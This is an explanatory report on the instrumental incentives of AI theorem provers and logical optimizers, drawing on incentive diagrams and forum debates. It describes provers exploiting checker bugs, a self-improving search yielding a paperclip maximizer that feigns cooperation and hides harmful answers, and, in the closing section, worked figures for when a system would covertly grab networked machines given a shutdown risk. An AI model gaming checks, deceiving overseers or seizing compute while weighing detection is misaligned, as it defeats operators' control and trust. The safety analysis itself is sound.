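# Instrumental incentives of an AI whose only objective is answering mathematical questions

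## What a mathematical question-answerer is, and what counts as an instrumental incentive

A mathematical question-answerer is a computer system that takes in a question of pure mathematics and returns a proof, a number, or a yes or no. The question is written as a formal statement, meaning a sentence in a language exact enough for a program to read. Such a system is a narrow case of what AI safety researchers call an Oracle AI. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) describes an Oracle AI as a system that only answers questions, and so affects the world only through the person who uses it. The paper focuses on "math oracles" and identifies two kinds of existing software as their precursors: computer algebra systems, which work out particular results such as an integral, and theorem provers, which people use to show that a general statement holds.

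Systems of this kind exist. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents AlphaProof, which learns by trial and reward to prove statements in Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs. General-purpose language models now prove statements in Lean too. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he found the proof with the company's model Claude and published it as roughly 17 million lines of Lean.

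Whether a machine that only answers mathematical questions has anything to gain from meddling with the world depends on exactly what it is trying to achieve. It may seem to have nothing to gain, and so to be about as harmless as a powerful machine can be, because mathematical statements are true or false whatever it does. Explaining why its objective matters takes a few ideas from mathematics and one from the study of incentives.

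### Proofs, and why checking them is the easy part

A proof is a chain of steps, each of which follows by a fixed rule from the axioms (the starting assumptions) or from earlier steps. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* gives the example that the sum of two even numbers is always even. Trying a few pairs suggests this is true, but a proof has to cover every pair. Any two even numbers can be written as 2m and 2n, where m and n are whole numbers, and their sum is 2(m + n), which is also even.

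In a formal proof, every step is explicit enough for a program to check. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a nearly minimal example, a proof that for natural numbers a and b, if a = b then b = a. Lean displays the hypothesis and the goal, the prover supplies a step that reverses the equation, and Lean expands that step into a complete proof term. A small program called the kernel then checks the term against the rules of the logic. This check requires no understanding of why the theorem is true or how the proof was found.

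Finding a proof can take far more work than checking one. A puzzle in *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal*, a forum post about a self-improving problem-solver, illustrates the difference. The task is to find which of the numbers 4, 5, −3, −5, −6 and 9 add up to zero. Anyone can check the suggestion 4, 5, −3, −6 with three additions, but finding a solution by trying every selection could mean testing up to 63 of them. Each further number doubles the count, so sixty numbers give more than a billion billion selections. Cleverer methods reduce the work, but nobody knows one that is fast on every such puzzle. The P versus NP problem is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly ("P=NP" means yes). РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* described it as still unsolved in late November 2026. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both published proofs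 of an algebraic analogue of the conjecture that P and NP differ, but that result does not settle the original, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) points out.

The Riemann proof shows the same gap between finding a proof and checking it. Alpöge worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, by his account in Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Two independent checking programs then accepted the finished proof in about 28 minutes and about three minutes, if the figures in HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a repost of a Japanese news report, are right. Business Today's *OpenAI says it cracked 90 year old, Navier Stokes maths problem* reports OpenAI's claim that it ran around 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours before they resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.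 So whether a system ever finds an answer can depend on its compute (the processing power, memory and running time available to it).

However, the kernel checks only the formal text. *AIProver* (2026), on translating ordinary mathematical writing into Lean, therefore uses a separate judge to check whether the formal theorem matches the human text exactly, with no added assumptions or dropped conditions. The Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its shared library, took the same care over the Riemann proof. Their joint statement, reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), lists four tests, of which the kernel performs only the last: the hypothesis is stated correctly, the code compiles, the code proves that exact statement, and the proof is valid.

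A team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen nevertheless thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. Because such mismatches can occur, this report calls an answer valid if it is mathematically correct and accepted if it passes the checker, which is whatever program or person decides whether an answer counts. The two nearly always coincide when the checker is good and the question is carefully worded.

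### Questions with no proof either way, and answers nobody has worked out

Some statements have neither a proof nor a refutation from a given set of axioms. Mathematicians call them undecidable, or independent of those axioms. For example, the axioms for a group, which describe operations that one can combine and undo, neither prove nor refute the statement that the order of two operations never matters. Adding integers and turning the faces of a Rubik's cube both satisfy the axioms, but order can change the result only for the cube.

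When the group axioms leave a statement undecided, one can settle it by adding an axiom, but in arithmetic there will always be other undecided statements. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, leaves some arithmetical statement undecided. Adding that statement as an axiom gives a new set that leaves another one undecided. A machine that searches for a proof or disproof of such a statement from those axioms will never finish, and an observer may be unable to tell its search from one that will eventually succeed.

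Logical uncertainty means not knowing the value of a fixed mathematical expression because it has not been worked out. For example, a reader who has not calculated the last digit of 7¹⁰⁰ might assign some probability to each of 1, 3, 7 and 9. The last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1, and 100 is a multiple of 4, so the answer is 1. She can reach this answer by computation alone, without learning anything new about the world.

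*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, contrasts such agents with Alexei, a video-game player who can hold an entire game in his head. Unlike real reasoners, Alexei is never unsure of logical facts, such as what a given sequence of button presses will do in a given deterministic game, though he may be unsure of empirical ones, such as which game he is playing.

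Nobody knows the value of the expression "10 if P=NP, otherwise 1". This is a logical expression, a formula whose value depends only on mathematics. The value is already either 10 or 1, and more computation might reveal which, but no observation will unless somebody else publishes the proof.

### An answer leaves the theorem where it was

If the system wrongly reports that 91 is prime, 91 is still 7 times 13. No output, however persuasive or widely believed, can make a false mathematical statement true, and the whole argument that mathematical questions are safe depends on this.

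Unlike mathematical questions, questions about people can have answers that become true because someone gives them. If a trusted forecaster announces that depositors are about to empty a bank, depositors may hear the forecast and empty it, even if they would not have done so otherwise. A system whose objective is to make correct forecasts can therefore succeed by choosing forecasts that make themselves true. A similar problem arises in software that recommends posts to users. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) considers a recommender that is rewarded for clicks. Emotional users' clicks may be easier to predict, so the recommender can raise its click rate by first showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

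A system that answers mathematical questions cannot improve its results by altering the theorem, because mathematical facts are fixed. But producing an answer still occupies a machine for some time, and the answer reaches a person who may believe it, build on it, and decide what to ask next. An answer can change these events, so the fixity of mathematics does not settle whether the system would gain by altering the computer or the person.

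### Incentives, means and knowledge

An instrumental incentive is a reason to bring something about only because it helps achieve the objective. For example, a chess player has an instrumental incentive to capture the opponent's queen only because doing so makes winning easier. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) observe in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that a goal and an environment together induce such incentives, so nobody needs to program them in explicitly.

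A causal influence diagram represents this with a node D for the system's decision, a node U for utility (whatever the system is maximizing) and nodes for other variables, with arrows from causes to effects. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X by supposing that the system acts optimally but X is set to X_d, the value it would have taken under some alternative decision d. Only X is changed directly, and the effects carry through to utility. The system has the incentive if this changes expected utility, so that E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U], for every optimal way of acting. *Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram allows for such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from D through X to U.

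In the recommender example, posts affect the user's opinions, which affect her clicks. The proposed repair is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user as she originally was. Changing her opinions then no longer affects the reward, so the system has no incentive to do it. The posts may still shift her opinions as a side effect, which means a system can do damage by influencing something it has no incentive to influence. The method shows whether a structure permits an incentive but not how strong the incentive is, and it depends on the arrows being drawn correctly.

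That definition does not separate whether a change would help from whether the system can bring it about. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even when it has no way of producing one. An older measure, the "value of control", counts the resignation because it measures only whether the program would do better if it could set that variable at will. The control incentive excludes the resignation because no arrow leads to it from the program's moves.

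Mathematical truth is even further outside an AI's control than that resignation. A prover that earns a reward for each proof would do better if a false statement it received were true, but it cannot make the statement true. More memory or a more lenient checker might also help the prover, and whether it can get them depends on how people have built and connected the system.

Instrumental incentives also depend on what a program knows about the world. A program trained only on formal statements has no evidence that computers or people exist, and the axioms of arithmetic do not imply that they do. This ignorance is a real protection and the best argument for training a prover on mathematics alone. The program still runs on a physical machine, its developers read its outputs, and it may be impossible to secure a computer completely even against human attackers, but the program would have to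 find such openings without knowing what they were. This protection is of little use for the systems now producing the most striking proofs. Claude, for example, is a general language model that can discuss data centres and mathematicians as readily as prime numbers.

An objective can give a system an incentive even when the system lacks the means or knowledge to act on it. A new tool or broader training data can later enable the system to do so, with no change to the objective.

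### What could go wrong with a theorem prover

An AI trained to take a statement in a formal language and return a machine-readable proof might cause trouble in a fairly small number of ways.

A mathematical question-answerer might find bugs in the proof checker instead of proofs. A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* argues that this is to be expected when a prover's training reward comes directly from the checker, because with enough exploration the model will find any flaw in the checker and exploit it. Producing a worthless proof this way is a failure, but not in itself a hostile act.

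People might misuse valid answers, for instance to break the cryptography that protects bank transfers. In that case the system works as intended and its users cause the harm. Some answers would be dangerous for anyone to have, whatever their intentions.

Or the system might learn something about the outside world and shape its outputs to get something from it, such as more computing power or an operator who asks easier questions. An operator is a person who sets the questions, runs the system or receives its answers. In the extreme case, the system concludes that a problem needs an astronomical amount of computing power and tries to take over whatever would provide it.

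Lastly, the design might be safe as described but become unsafe after a small change, or training might give the system preferences about much more than theorems.

*Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* considers much the same dangers for its own problem-solver. In one case, an optimizer delivers a software design that meets the specification but contains a "bug" that breaks into computers on the internet and connects them to the optimizer. The post describes this as unlikely, because the program would keep only changes to itself that immediately raised its score, and so would never give up performance now for resources later. It says the biggest danger seems to be misuse by people.

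Outputs shaped to gain compute or easier questions are the items on the list that an instrumental incentive would produce most directly, and they are the hardest to reconcile with the idea of a harmless calculator. Why would a system that "cares only about mathematics" care who asks the questions? That phrase can describe two different objectives.

The expression objective is the aim of picking the option with the highest mathematically defined value, with no term for anything that happens in the world. The standard example is a logical optimizer, an algorithm that receives a set of logical expressions and tries to return the one with the highest value. Given "3 + 4" and "2 × 6 − 3", it should return "2 × 6 − 3", because 9 is more than 7.

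The success objective is to bring about a particular event, at a specific time and place, in which the system itself returns an answer that is correct or that the checker accepts.

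## Optimizing the value of a logical expression

Donald Hobson proposed the logical optimizer in a forum post about building a powerful AI before deciding what it should aim for. Developers would first perfect the part that searches for good options, then add a definition of what people value. The plan is safe only if the search part has no incentive to influence the world while the developers are improving it.

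Hobson's optimizer takes a finite set of real-valued expressions and tries to return the one with the highest value. A request for a proof can be posed this way by including the expression "1 if s is a proof of the theorem, otherwise 0" for every string s of up to a million characters. An algorithm that returns an expression worth 1 has found a proof. There are too many of these expressions to write out, but Hobson also allows the set to be described instead of listed. The algorithm can then rule out whole groups of expressions by general reasoning, or start from promising ones and vary them, as evolution does.

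### Two algorithms and four expressions

One of Hobson's two algorithms searches for proofs of theorems of the form E > q, where E is one of the expressions and q is a rational number written out in full, such as 8.99. When its time is up, it returns the expression E from the theorem it has proved with the largest q.

His other algorithm estimates values instead of proving bounds. It gets the estimates from a logical inductor, a kind of algorithm that Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues designed for reasoning under logical uncertainty in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises the probabilities as it computes.

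The construction resembles a stock market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Garrabrant and colleagues require, roughly, that no trading strategy a computer can carry out quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If the prices never came to reflect a simple pattern among the true statements, a trader could exploit it forever. The prices must therefore come to reflect such patterns, often long before the algorithm has the resources to work out the statements one by one.

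Hobson's example has four expressions. Two are ordinary arithmetic, and the other two are bets in opposite directions on whether P=NP.

| Expression | Value if P=NP | Value if P≠NP | Lowest possible value | Estimate if P=NP has probability 0.04 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 + 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 if P=NP, otherwise 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.36 |
| 0 if P=NP, otherwise 11 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 10.56 |
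| 2 × 6 − 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

He says that with little compute both algorithms would return 2 × 6 − 3. This is right for proof search. A few lines of arithmetic prove that 2 × 6 − 3 exceeds 8.99. The bet on P=NP is worth at least 1 and the bet against it at least 0, but proving a higher lower bound for either bet would require settling the P versus NP problem. In effect, proof search picks the expression with the highest worst-case value, which here is 9.

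The estimator compares average values, so it may choose differently. If it assigns probability p to P=NP, the bet on P=NP is worth 10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p, and the bet against it is worth 0p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 11p. The bet against P=NP is worth more than 9 whenever p is below 2/11, or about 18%. The bet on P=NP is worth more than 9 only when p is above 8/9, or about 89%. Hobson's claim therefore holds for the estimator only if p lies between those two figures.

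The paper's logical inductor is far too slow for a question like this, but the opinions of computer scientists suggest what a well-informed p would be. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, a post on his blog about complexity theory, Aaronson (2026) puts his confidence that P≠NP at 96%, which makes p 0.04 and the bet against P=NP worth 10.56. His confidence had fallen from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic announced refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, which, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret*, holds that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. The proofs of the algebraic analogue of P≠NP then raised it to 96%. At all three levels, the bet against P=NP is worth more than 10, so an estimator with Aaronson's beliefs would never have returned 2 × 6 − 3 and would have accepted a small risk of returning an expression worth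 nothing.

Polls of researchers are of limited use here because they measure how many people believe that P≠NP, not how confident those people are. *Guess Which Way?* (2024) reports three polls by William Gasarch in which the share of researchers who believed that P≠NP rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019, when it was 99% among experts. Somebody who is 80% sure that P≠NP counts as a believer in the poll, but with p at 0.2 the bet against P=NP is worth only 8.8, less than the 9 from 2 × 6 − 3.

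An estimator that has barely started work might well set p to one half because it has no better estimate. Both bets are then worth 5.5, and Hobson's answer is correct. But using little compute does not guarantee a p in the middle range, because a logical inductor's guarantees apply in the long run and barely constrain its early prices.

Hobson says that either algorithm would return one of the two bets if given vast compute. This assumes that the axioms in use settle P versus NP. If they don't, proof search would keep returning 2 × 6 − 3 forever, even though one of the bets is worth more (10 or 11) whether or not P equals NP.

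### Why the objective gives no reason to acquire anything

If the axioms settle the question, enough extra compute would let proof search return an expression with a value of 10 or 11 instead of 9. But under the expression objective, this improvement does not give the algorithm a reason to get more compute.

The expression objective ranks four options by their numerical values. Getting a faster computer is not one of the options and would not change any of the values. The bet against P=NP, for example, has the same value on a laptop, in a data centre or with no computer running. In a causal influence diagram of this objective, one arrow runs directly from the decision to utility, since the choice of expression determines the value. Memory, electricity and the operator's opinions have no arrow into utility, so the AI has no incentive to control them.

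The people who run the optimizer do have a reason to buy a faster computer, because they want better answers. Their reason would become the system's reason only if its options included something like "get the computer, then choose", with a value that depended on what the system would go on to return. That value depends on whether the seller delivers the machine and whether anybody unplugs it. These are facts about the world, and the expression objective has no term for them. (Hobson points out that one can turn a logical optimizer into an agent by giving it expressions about the consequences of actions.)

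Consider, as a limiting case, an agent that can act in the world but whose utility is a mathematical constant, the value of "10 if P=NP, otherwise 1". If it assigns probability p to P=NP, its expected utility is 1 + 9p for every action, so it has no incentive to seize a data centre. Proving that P=NP would raise its estimate to 10 but not its utility, which would have been 10 all along.

This agent also has no incentive to leave the data centre alone. All its actions are tied in value, so its behaviour depends entirely on how its program breaks ties. Lacking an incentive to do harm is therefore a weaker assurance than having a reason to avoid it. A logical optimizer is more useful than this agent because its choice affects the value it gets, but only through which expression it returns.

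### A logical optimizer that looks for better ones

How well a program chooses between expressions is also a mathematical question, if it is set up correctly. Hobson uses this to have one logical optimizer search for a better one.

He begins with a prior, which here means a rule that gives each possible set of expressions a weight. It might favour simple sets, or sets resembling the problems that people want solved. The candidates are short programs that take in a set of expressions and pick one. If a program does not choose quickly enough, a default rule chooses for it, either at random or by taking the first expression on the list. A program's score is the average value of what it picks, with each set counted according to its weight:

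score(P) = Σ w(A) × value(P's pick from A),

where the sum runs over the sets A and w(A) is the weight of each. The scores are themselves numbers fixed by mathematics, so "the score of program P" is a logical expression. The existing optimizer can take in one such expression for each candidate and return the highest it can find. The winning program becomes the new optimizer, and the process can start again. Hobson thought that, with a reasonably efficient optimizer to begin with and a sensible prior, it could run away to almost the greatest efficiency possible.

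Suppose there are only two sets, each with a weight of one half: {2 × 6 − 3, 3 + 4} and {5, the last digit of 7⁹⁸}. The last digit of 7⁹⁸ is 9. A program that always takes the first expression gets 9 and 5, so it scores 7. A program that always takes the last one gets 7 and 9, so it scores 8. A program that works out every value gets 9 both times, so it scores 9. But if this program runs out of time on 7⁹⁸ and defaults to the first expression, it gets 9 and 5 and scores 7, which is less than the program that always takes the last expression.

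So the time limit can determine which program is best. Hobson does not say whether "quickly enough" means steps of computation or seconds, and hardware matters only if it means seconds.

Suppose first that the limit counts abstract steps, meaning operations of an idealized, mathematically defined machine. If the calculating program needs a million steps for 7⁹⁸, it scores 9 with a limit of two million steps and 7 with a limit of half a million, whatever computer runs it. Faster hardware shortens the developers' wait but doesn't change any program's score. The scores are logical expressions, so the argument that the objective gives no reason to acquire anything applies fully.

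Now suppose that the limit is one second on the clock. On a computer that performs half a million steps a second, the calculating program fails on 7⁹⁸ and scores 7. On one that performs two million, it scores 9. The score now depends on a physical fact about the machine, so it is no longer a logical expression, and an arrow runs from hardware to score. A candidate that could move itself to a faster machine while being timed, or push other programs off the processor, would outscore an otherwise identical candidate that could not. There may be no candidate with these abilities, but selection by the clock would favour one that had them.

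A developer could switch from counting steps to measuring seconds, because seconds are easy to measure and are what she pays for, and not notice that the change matters. She can avoid the problem and still favour fast programs by using a fixed formula that estimates running time on a specified reference machine. The estimate may be somewhat wrong for the real computer, but nothing that happens to that computer can change it.

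### Hobson's claim of safety and his later warning

Hobson suspected that a logical optimizer could fully improve itself on real hardware without disaster. He did not think this would even require homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data that could help contain a dangerous program. In his view, logical optimizers are not AIs, because they resolve only logical uncertainty, have no concept of uncertainty about an external world, do not update on evidence, and barely have a utility function.

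He thought the basic idea was more likely than not to be sound, and he asked readers to check it. He also warned that someone clever but foolish could easily turn the optimizer into a paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI that converts everything within reach into paperclips, and he advised against putting a fully improved optimizer online.

He later added a warning at the head of the post that the idea is unsafe unless the process optimizes only for the intended thing. An early logical optimizer might produce a paperclip maximizer when asked for a better program. The paperclip maximizer would pretend to cooperate, giving good solutions to most problems but hiding harmful ones where people were likely to come across them. Even if the first optimizer contained no such program, the search could find one by chance during self-improvement.

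The scoring rule makes it hard to exclude programs that occasionally pick a harmful expression. Suppose the prior covers a thousand sets with equal weight, and every expression is worth between 0 and 10. A program that picks the best expression from 999 sets and a harmful, worthless one from the last has an average score at most 10/1000, or 0.01, below the maximum. A harmless program that is slightly worse at mathematics could easily score lower. A perfect search over all programs would select one that picks the best expression every time, which may be what Hobson meant by optimizing for the intended thing and only that. Real searches stop at programs that are very good but not perfect, so they could select the harmful one.

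*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) discusses the same problem in machine learning, where developers specify an objective and a training process then sets the program's parameters. The resulting program may itself be an optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one it was trained under. Even if Hobson's scores are purely mathematical, with the limit counted in steps and no reward for anything in the world, the search can still return a program that has objectives about the world. The argument about the expression objective therefore applies to a system that has that objective, but not to every system selected using it.

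Readers raised two other objections in the comments. One is that each generation of the optimizer might be able to prove less than the last. Gödel showed that a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. For related reasons, an optimizer that reasons from such axioms cannot prove in general that a successor that relies on the same axioms will behave well. It may therefore pick a successor that relies on weaker axioms, and that successor will do the same. The commenter compared this to the shortening of telomeres, the caps on chromosomes, as cells divide.

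This objection is more about how far the optimizer would improve than about its safety. It is also weaker where the optimizer can run a candidate on test problems. The optimizer can check any proof the candidate finds, so it needs to trust the candidate's axioms only when it has to accept proofs before seeing them. The commenter thought that logical inductors might help, since they do not require certainty, but that Hobson would have to explain how.

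The other objection concerned malign priors. The universal prior, a standard theoretical prior, considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. Paul Christiano has argued that some of these programs would contain intelligent agents who try to influence whoever relies on the prior. The commenter worried that such agents would choose well during testing and do something else once they believed they were in real use.

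The reply was that Hobson's prior is over the questions, not the candidate programs. If the prior were full of malign agents, developers would be selecting an optimizer for its ability to answer mathematical questions about malign agents, which does not seem especially dangerous. The objector accepted this and said he had misread the terminology. According to the same reply, though, there would be trouble if the candidate programs were malign, which is the case described in the warning at the top of the post.

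### Solving a problem and steering the world

*Two senses of "optimizer"* (Skalse, 2019) offers a more general way to separate a logical optimizer from a dangerous agent, by distinguishing two meanings of "optimizer". In the first, a system solves a computational optimization problem, as a linear program solver does when it finds the most profitable mix of products that a factory can make from limited materials. In the second, a system optimizes its environment, meaning it systematically pushes its surroundings in some direction. People do this, and so do programs trained by reward, within whatever environment they run in.

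Running an optimization algorithm and steering an environment toward an outcome are separate properties, and a system can have either one alone. If somebody connected a linear program solver to the controls of a video game, its output would not push the game in any particular direction, unless the connection were especially ingenious. Conversely, a simple learning program can store a table of which action has worked well in each situation and learn to steer a game very reliably. While it plays, it only looks up the next action and runs no optimization algorithm internally.

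Skalse thinks some well-known arguments about AI switch from one sense to the other. His main example is a passage from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* about software that people use as a tool. Bostrom imagines that the software plans its own search, including which areas to explore and how to use its computing resources. While looking for a good plan, it might find one that starts by acquiring more computational resources and eliminating "potential interrupters (such as human beings)". Skalse objects that running a powerful optimization algorithm does not imply choosing outputs for their effect on the environment, and that Bostrom does not explain how he gets from one to the other.

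However, Bostrom's example of the software's internal criterion suggests what would justify the jump. The criterion is a high enough probability of finding a solution within the allotted time, which is a success objective. Finding a solution in time is an event in the world, and extra hardware or a lack of interruptions could make it more likely. Bostrom's conclusion is reasonable if the software ranks plans by that probability and its plans can include physical actions. But if it ranks only expressions by their values, Skalse is right that the conclusion doesn't follow, however powerful the search becomes.

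Skalse anticipates the objection that a problem-solver is just a system that optimizes the state of its own computer, since every computation is physical and a computer has no sharp boundary between inside and outside. On this view, the two kinds of optimizer differ only in which part of the world they act on.

He answers by comparing two machines. One solves very large linear programs very quickly. The other solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from turning it off while it works. Only the second is optimizing the state of its computer. This difference is not a matter of power, since the first machine might be the better solver.

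One commenter objected that an algorithm never really runs; what runs is matter arranged so that its behaviour matches the algorithm. The match can break, or it can hold while the matter also does things nobody intended. He concluded that every problem-solver also optimizes its environment, and that engineers have so far kept this within guardrails. Skalse replied that this view is possible but often misleading, and that people should examine how well the distinction between problem-solvers and optimizers holds in each case instead of assuming an answer.

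Another commenter distinguished changing the environment from optimizing it, which seems right. Any computer changes its surroundings by running, if only by warming the room. To optimize them, it must systematically bring about a particular state, and a linear program solver does not select for a warm room. The physical objection shows that an algorithm's mathematical description cannot rule out harm from the machine that runs it, but not that the machine has an incentive to cause harm.

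The same commenter described how this distinction could fail. Suppose an optimizer searches for the program that will give it an answer soonest, and runs it. One candidate might send electricity through the computer in a pattern that emits radio waves. Those waves reach a nearby wireless router, through which the program breaks into a bank account, buys better hardware and has someone install it. If this produced the answer sooner than plain calculation, the optimizer would select it, and would be changing the world to solve a purely mathematical problem.

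The example is far-fetched, and it assumes that the optimizer can predict the behaviour of routers, banks and delivery firms. One reply in the thread argued that an optimization algorithm inside a very intelligent system need not have access to everything the system knows. The commenter answered that the program the algorithm selected might learn about the world itself, using its hardware as a crude sensor. But he agreed that the design mattered, and he suggested the same fix that works for Hobson's time limit, which is to optimize a fixed function that estimates speed, as complexity theorists do, instead of speed itself. Buying hardware would then not improve the radio plan's score.

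A separate comment attributed the danger to the training procedure rather than the solver. A problem-solver will not generally rewrite itself into a system that optimizes its environment, but training can turn it into one. The commenter thought it very likely that, in many cases, training would produce a problem-solver early on and an optimizer of the environment later.

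## Optimizing one's own success: when more compute is worth acquiring

A system with the success objective gets a utility of 1 if it returns a correct answer before its deadline and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is its probability of succeeding.

Suppose a computer has to prove a theorem by noon on Friday. What counts as a proof does not depend on the computer or the date, but whether the computer prints one in time does. Failure is unavoidable if the theorem has no proof, but the computer may also fail because its search is too slow, it runs out of memory, or someone unplugs it. A system that can influence its speed, memory or power supply can make its own success more likely.

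A deadline can give the system a reason to want a faster computer. Without one, a search that keeps trying strings and is certain to reach a proof eventually, if one exists, is just as sure to succeed on a slow computer as on a fast one, provided nobody interrupts it. An objective that ignores the date then gives no reason to want the faster computer, though extra memory could still help, since some searches do not fit on a small machine. The system's surroundings still matter, because a search that may need a century leaves more time for somebody to switch the system off before it finishes.

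### The value of the expression that comes out

The expression objective is easy to misstate. "Return the expression with the highest value" could mean "pick the expression in this set that has the highest value", which is the expression objective. It could also mean "see to it that the expression you end up printing has as high a value as possible". The value is purely mathematical on both readings, but the second also depends on what the machine ends up printing, which is an event. We call this second aim the in-between objective.

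The two readings agree if the system only has to decide which expression to print, but they can differ if it also decides what to do beforehand. With the probability of P=NP at 0.04, the best of Hobson's four expressions is the bet against P=NP, which has an expected value of 10.56. If a bigger computer were certain to settle the question in time, the system would print whichever bet had won, and the expected value of what it prints would be 0.04 × 10 + 0.96 × 11 = 10.96. The bigger computer is therefore worth 0.40 under the in-between objective.

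The bigger computer is worth more when the system has less information. If the probability is one half, the best choice without further calculation is 2 × 6 − 3, worth 9, and the bigger computer raises the expected value to 10.5. In both cases, the bigger computer affects only which expression the system prints.

This objective is the usual one in metareasoning, the study of how a program should decide what to compute. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the problem as a decision process in which the states are the program's beliefs and the actions are computations. The program receives an external reward only when it stops deliberating and makes its decision. A program that plans its calculations this way is maximizing the value of its eventual decision, minus a penalty for the calculations. A logical optimizer with a sophisticated search controller could therefore contain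 the in-between objective, even if the part that compares finished estimates had only the expression objective.

Such a controller need not have any way to get a bigger computer. Russell and Subramanian (1995) point out that choosing an action takes computation, which takes time, so perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments. They look instead for the best program that a given machine can run. With the machine fixed, the controller decides only what to calculate next. If somebody adds "rent a second machine" to its options, it can evaluate that option the same way it evaluates a calculation.

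### Drawing the objectives as diagrams

The causal test from Everitt and colleagues can show where compute enters. It looks for a chain of arrows from the decision through a variable X to utility. The first half of the proof that the test works shows that without such a chain, the substitution in their definition makes no difference. If no chain runs from the decision to X, X takes the same value whatever the system does, and if no chain runs from X to utility, replacing the value of X doesn't change utility. The second half shows how to build an example with an incentive for any diagram that contains the chain.

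In the diagram for the expression objective, the choice of expression leads straight to utility, and compute belongs upstream of that choice, if it appears at all. More compute gives better estimates, which inform the choice. Everitt and colleagues treat this separately, as value of information. A variable has value of information if the system would do better by observing it before deciding. For example, the answer to P versus NP has value of information for a system choosing between the two bets. But these diagrams contain no loops, so no arrow can lead from the choice back to the estimates behind it, and no chain runs from the decision through compute to utility.

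For the in-between objective, the diagram needs an earlier decision about what to do before printing anything. The method handles one decision at a time, but fixing in advance how the system will make the later decisions reduces a case with several decisions to a case with one. The final choice of expression then becomes an ordinary variable that depends on the estimates. The diagram now has a chain from the earlier decision through compute, the estimates, and the printed expression to utility.

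The success objective has a similar causal diagram. The decision affects how much compute the system has, compute affects whether a correct answer appears before the deadline, and that determines utility. The decision also affects utility through whether anybody interrupts the work. The truth of the theorem affects the system's success too, but the decision has no effect on it.

Two designers could diagram the same program and disagree about whether it has an incentive to acquire compute. A designer who includes only the program's final choice of expression will find no such incentive, but one who also includes its choice of how to work may find one. The larger diagram is right if the program chooses how to work and its options include getting hardware. The designers can't learn whether this is true from the wording of the program's objective.

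### What fifty more units are worth

Suppose that a system with c units of compute has a chance of finding a proof equal to

P(c) = 1 − e^(−c/100).

In this search, each further unit of compute has about a 1% chance of turning up a proof, however many units have already failed. With 50 units, the chance of finding a proof is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 0.39.

The system can also use 10 of its units to get 50 more, perhaps by finding idle machines on the same network and moving part of the search onto them. It then has 50 − 10 + 50 = 90 units to search with, and its chance of a proof rises to 1 − e^(−0.9), or 0.59. This plan is better under the success objective because it makes a proof more likely, so the system doesn't need a separate preference for hardware to choose it.

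But somebody may notice the borrowed machines and stop the whole run, which leaves no chance of success. If the probability of this is q, acquiring compute gives a chance of 0.59 × (1 − q), compared with 0.39 for leaving the other machines alone. Acquiring is better only if q is below 1 − 0.39/0.59, which is about 0.34. The break-even point depends heavily on how much compute the system already has:

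| Units at the start | Chance of a proof without acquiring | Chance after spending 10 to gain 50 | Break-even risk of a shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| 200 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.002 |

A system with 20 units would do better by taking the gamble even if it were more likely than not to be caught. With 500 units, a risk of one in four hundred is enough to make the gamble a bad one. Giving a system plenty of compute for its task therefore greatly weakens the incentive but does not remove it, because with no risk at all, even the system with 500 units would do slightly better by acquiring more. How much compute is plenty also depends on the problem. If a theorem were ten times as hard, so that the exponent was −c/1000, 500 units would give only a 0.39 chance of success.

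The break-even risk also depends on the penalty for being caught. If the operators only take back the borrowed machines and let the system continue with its remaining 40 units, its chance of a proof after being caught is 0.33 instead of zero. For a system that starts with 50 units, the break-even risk then rises from 0.34 to 0.76.

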